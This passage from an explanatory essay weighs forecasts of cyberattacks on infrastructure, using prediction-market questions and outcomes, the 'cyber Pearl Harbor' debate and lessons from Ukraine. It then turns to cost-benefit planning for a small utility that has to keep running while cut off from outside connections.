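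A person who answered "no" to every question would have been right on 30 of the 31. Metaculus scores a forecast from 0 for 50% up to 1 for certainty in the right answer, with negative scores for bad misses. Its weighted forecast averaged 0.64 on these questions, compared with 0.33 across the whole site. Giving "no" a 90% chance every time would have averaged about 0.75. Nobody could have known beforehand that 90% was a good choice, but the result suggests that forecasters slightly overestimated the chance of dramatic events. Brooks and colleagues concluded that major incidents are rarer than the attention they get suggests, and recommended asking more questions about trends.

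A forecaster who always answers "no" can be right most of the time and still miss the start of every conflict. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military system for predicting crises, which found that a model could reach about 80% accuracy largely by predicting that the present would continue.

Forecasting sites have also asked about attacks on infrastructure. Good Judgment Open asked about a deadly Russian cyberattack in *Between 4 March 2022 and 4 September 2022 will a NATO member* (2022) and a highly destructive Iranian one in *Will the US publicly accuse Iran of committing an act of cyberwar* (2025). On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked about an AI cyberattack in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed, asked *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant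 disruption* (2025) and *In the next 18 months, will a Russian government cyber attack occur* (2024).

| Event | Final crowd forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Russian cyberattack kills at least five people in a NATO country, March–September 2022 | 3.85% | No |
| AI cyberattack causes a $1 billion infrastructure disaster in a G20 country before 2025 | 1% | No |
| US accuses Iran of a highly destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, late June to December 2025 | 11% | No |
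| State-backed attack using AI disrupts a G20 country's infrastructure, December 2025–June 2026 | 4% | No |
| Russian cyberattack does physical damage to energy or transport in a NATO country, October 2024–December 2025 | 4% | Apparently yes, in Poland |

The last question closed on 1 January 2026, three days after attackers damaged controllers at Polish wind and solar farms. Under RAND's criteria, damage to equipment counted only if the attackers were working for the Russian government, as most investigators believe they were. The crowd forecast was still 4% because almost nobody outside Poland knew of the attack yet.

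One such miss does not show that the forecasters were bad, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. If all five probabilities were right and the events were independent, the chance of at least one happening was about 22%. But a Polish plant manager who read the forecast would have found it hard to use, because it covered every energy and transport site in more than thirty countries.

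The questions also leave out much of what utilities face. The one about Iran excluded tampering with water systems unless it caused deaths and substantial injury, so the American attacks of July 2026 would not have counted. Longer forecasts are even harder to check. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts it surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while superforecasters gave 70%. These figures are compatible with the 1% for a disaster before 2025 because they cover a much longer period.

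### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

People have warned of an electronic or cyber Pearl Harbor since the early 1990s. Leon Panetta used the phrase in a 2012 speech about the power grid. The Sociable quotes Jeremy Jurgens of the World Economic Forum as saying in January 2023 that geopolitical instability made a catastrophic cyber event "likely in the next two years". Those two years passed without an attack that most people would call catastrophic, although Jurgens gave no definition that would settle the matter.

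Sceptics think the comparison is misleading. The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in 2012 that no cyberattack had ever amounted to an act of war, and that such attacks are better described as sabotage, spying or subversion. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the best test so far, because a capable attacker had strong reason to cause as much damage as it could. Many Western observers expected a cyberattack that would black out the country, but it never came, according to the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025), in a passage reposted by Res Publica. Ukraine's defences mostly held, and Russia coordinated its hacking poorly with its fighting.

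Russian hackers still disrupted a satellite network as the invasion of Ukraine began. Wilde reports in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, that they later aimed less at military targets and more at public services and energy companies. A country that can fire missiles at a power station has less need to hack it, and missiles did far more damage to Ukraine's grid than hacking did.

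The war in Ukraine weakens the claim that a cyberattack alone could cripple a prepared country. Ukraine had been under cyberattack since 2015 and had Western help, so it is a less reliable guide to how an unprepared country would fare. Peacetime years without a catastrophic attack are also weak evidence about the risk in a war. By the rule of three, 35 such years are compatible with a rate as high as about one attack every twelve years, even if the danger had stayed constant. A state that had gained access to infrastructure for use in a war would have no reason to use it before then.

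Morning Overview's *CISA tells water utilities and transportation networks to prepare* reports that the federal government now uses coordinated sabotage during an international conflict as a planning scenario. US agencies accuse China of preparing for such sabotage through the Volt Typhoon group. The July 2026 attacks, a wave of small disruptions during a war, were closer to this scenario than to a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor.

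### Planning to operate while cut off

A utility can prepare without settling these disputes by planning to keep its service going if it loses every outside connection, whatever the cause. More generally, Brown and Cox recommend that governments stop guessing where risk is highest and calculate which investments would best help infrastructure keep working or recover quickly. US policy moved partly in that direction in 2007, when the national homeland security strategy shifted its emphasis from managing risk to increasing resilience.

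For the town's pumping station, the plan would cover a week without the modem, the contractor or the screen. The operators need practice running the pump by hand, and they need to know how long the tank lasts and who will drive to the hut at night. They also need the contractor's number and the pump settings on paper, and an offline copy of the PLC's program.

The plan also covers ice storms, failures of the phone network and faulty software updates, so the town can justify it without a good estimate of the chance of attack. If, to use invented figures, the plan costs $5,000 a year and would prevent a $400,000 loss, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a long disconnection from any cause is above 5,000 ÷ 400,000 = 1.25%. If storms and breakdowns alone account for 2%, the plan pays for itself whatever the chance of an attack.

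This approach has limits. Some industrial processes move too fast for people to control by hand, and a utility with hundreds of unattended sites cannot send someone to each. Attackers can also adapt to it, for example by attacking many towns at once. Planners still need some forecast to decide whether a utility should prepare to operate on its own for three days or three months.

Utilities also have to decide when to disconnect equipment from the internet. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that waiting for an unmistakable warning is a poor basis for planning. A utility can choose in advance how likely an attack must be before it disconnects. If a week of manual operation costs $4,000 and an attack would cost $400,000, disconnecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack that week is above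 1%, so a warning that is far from certain could justify it. A town that disconnected for a week after each of twelve vague warnings a year would spend $48,000, and might find it cheaper to take its pump off the public internet permanently.
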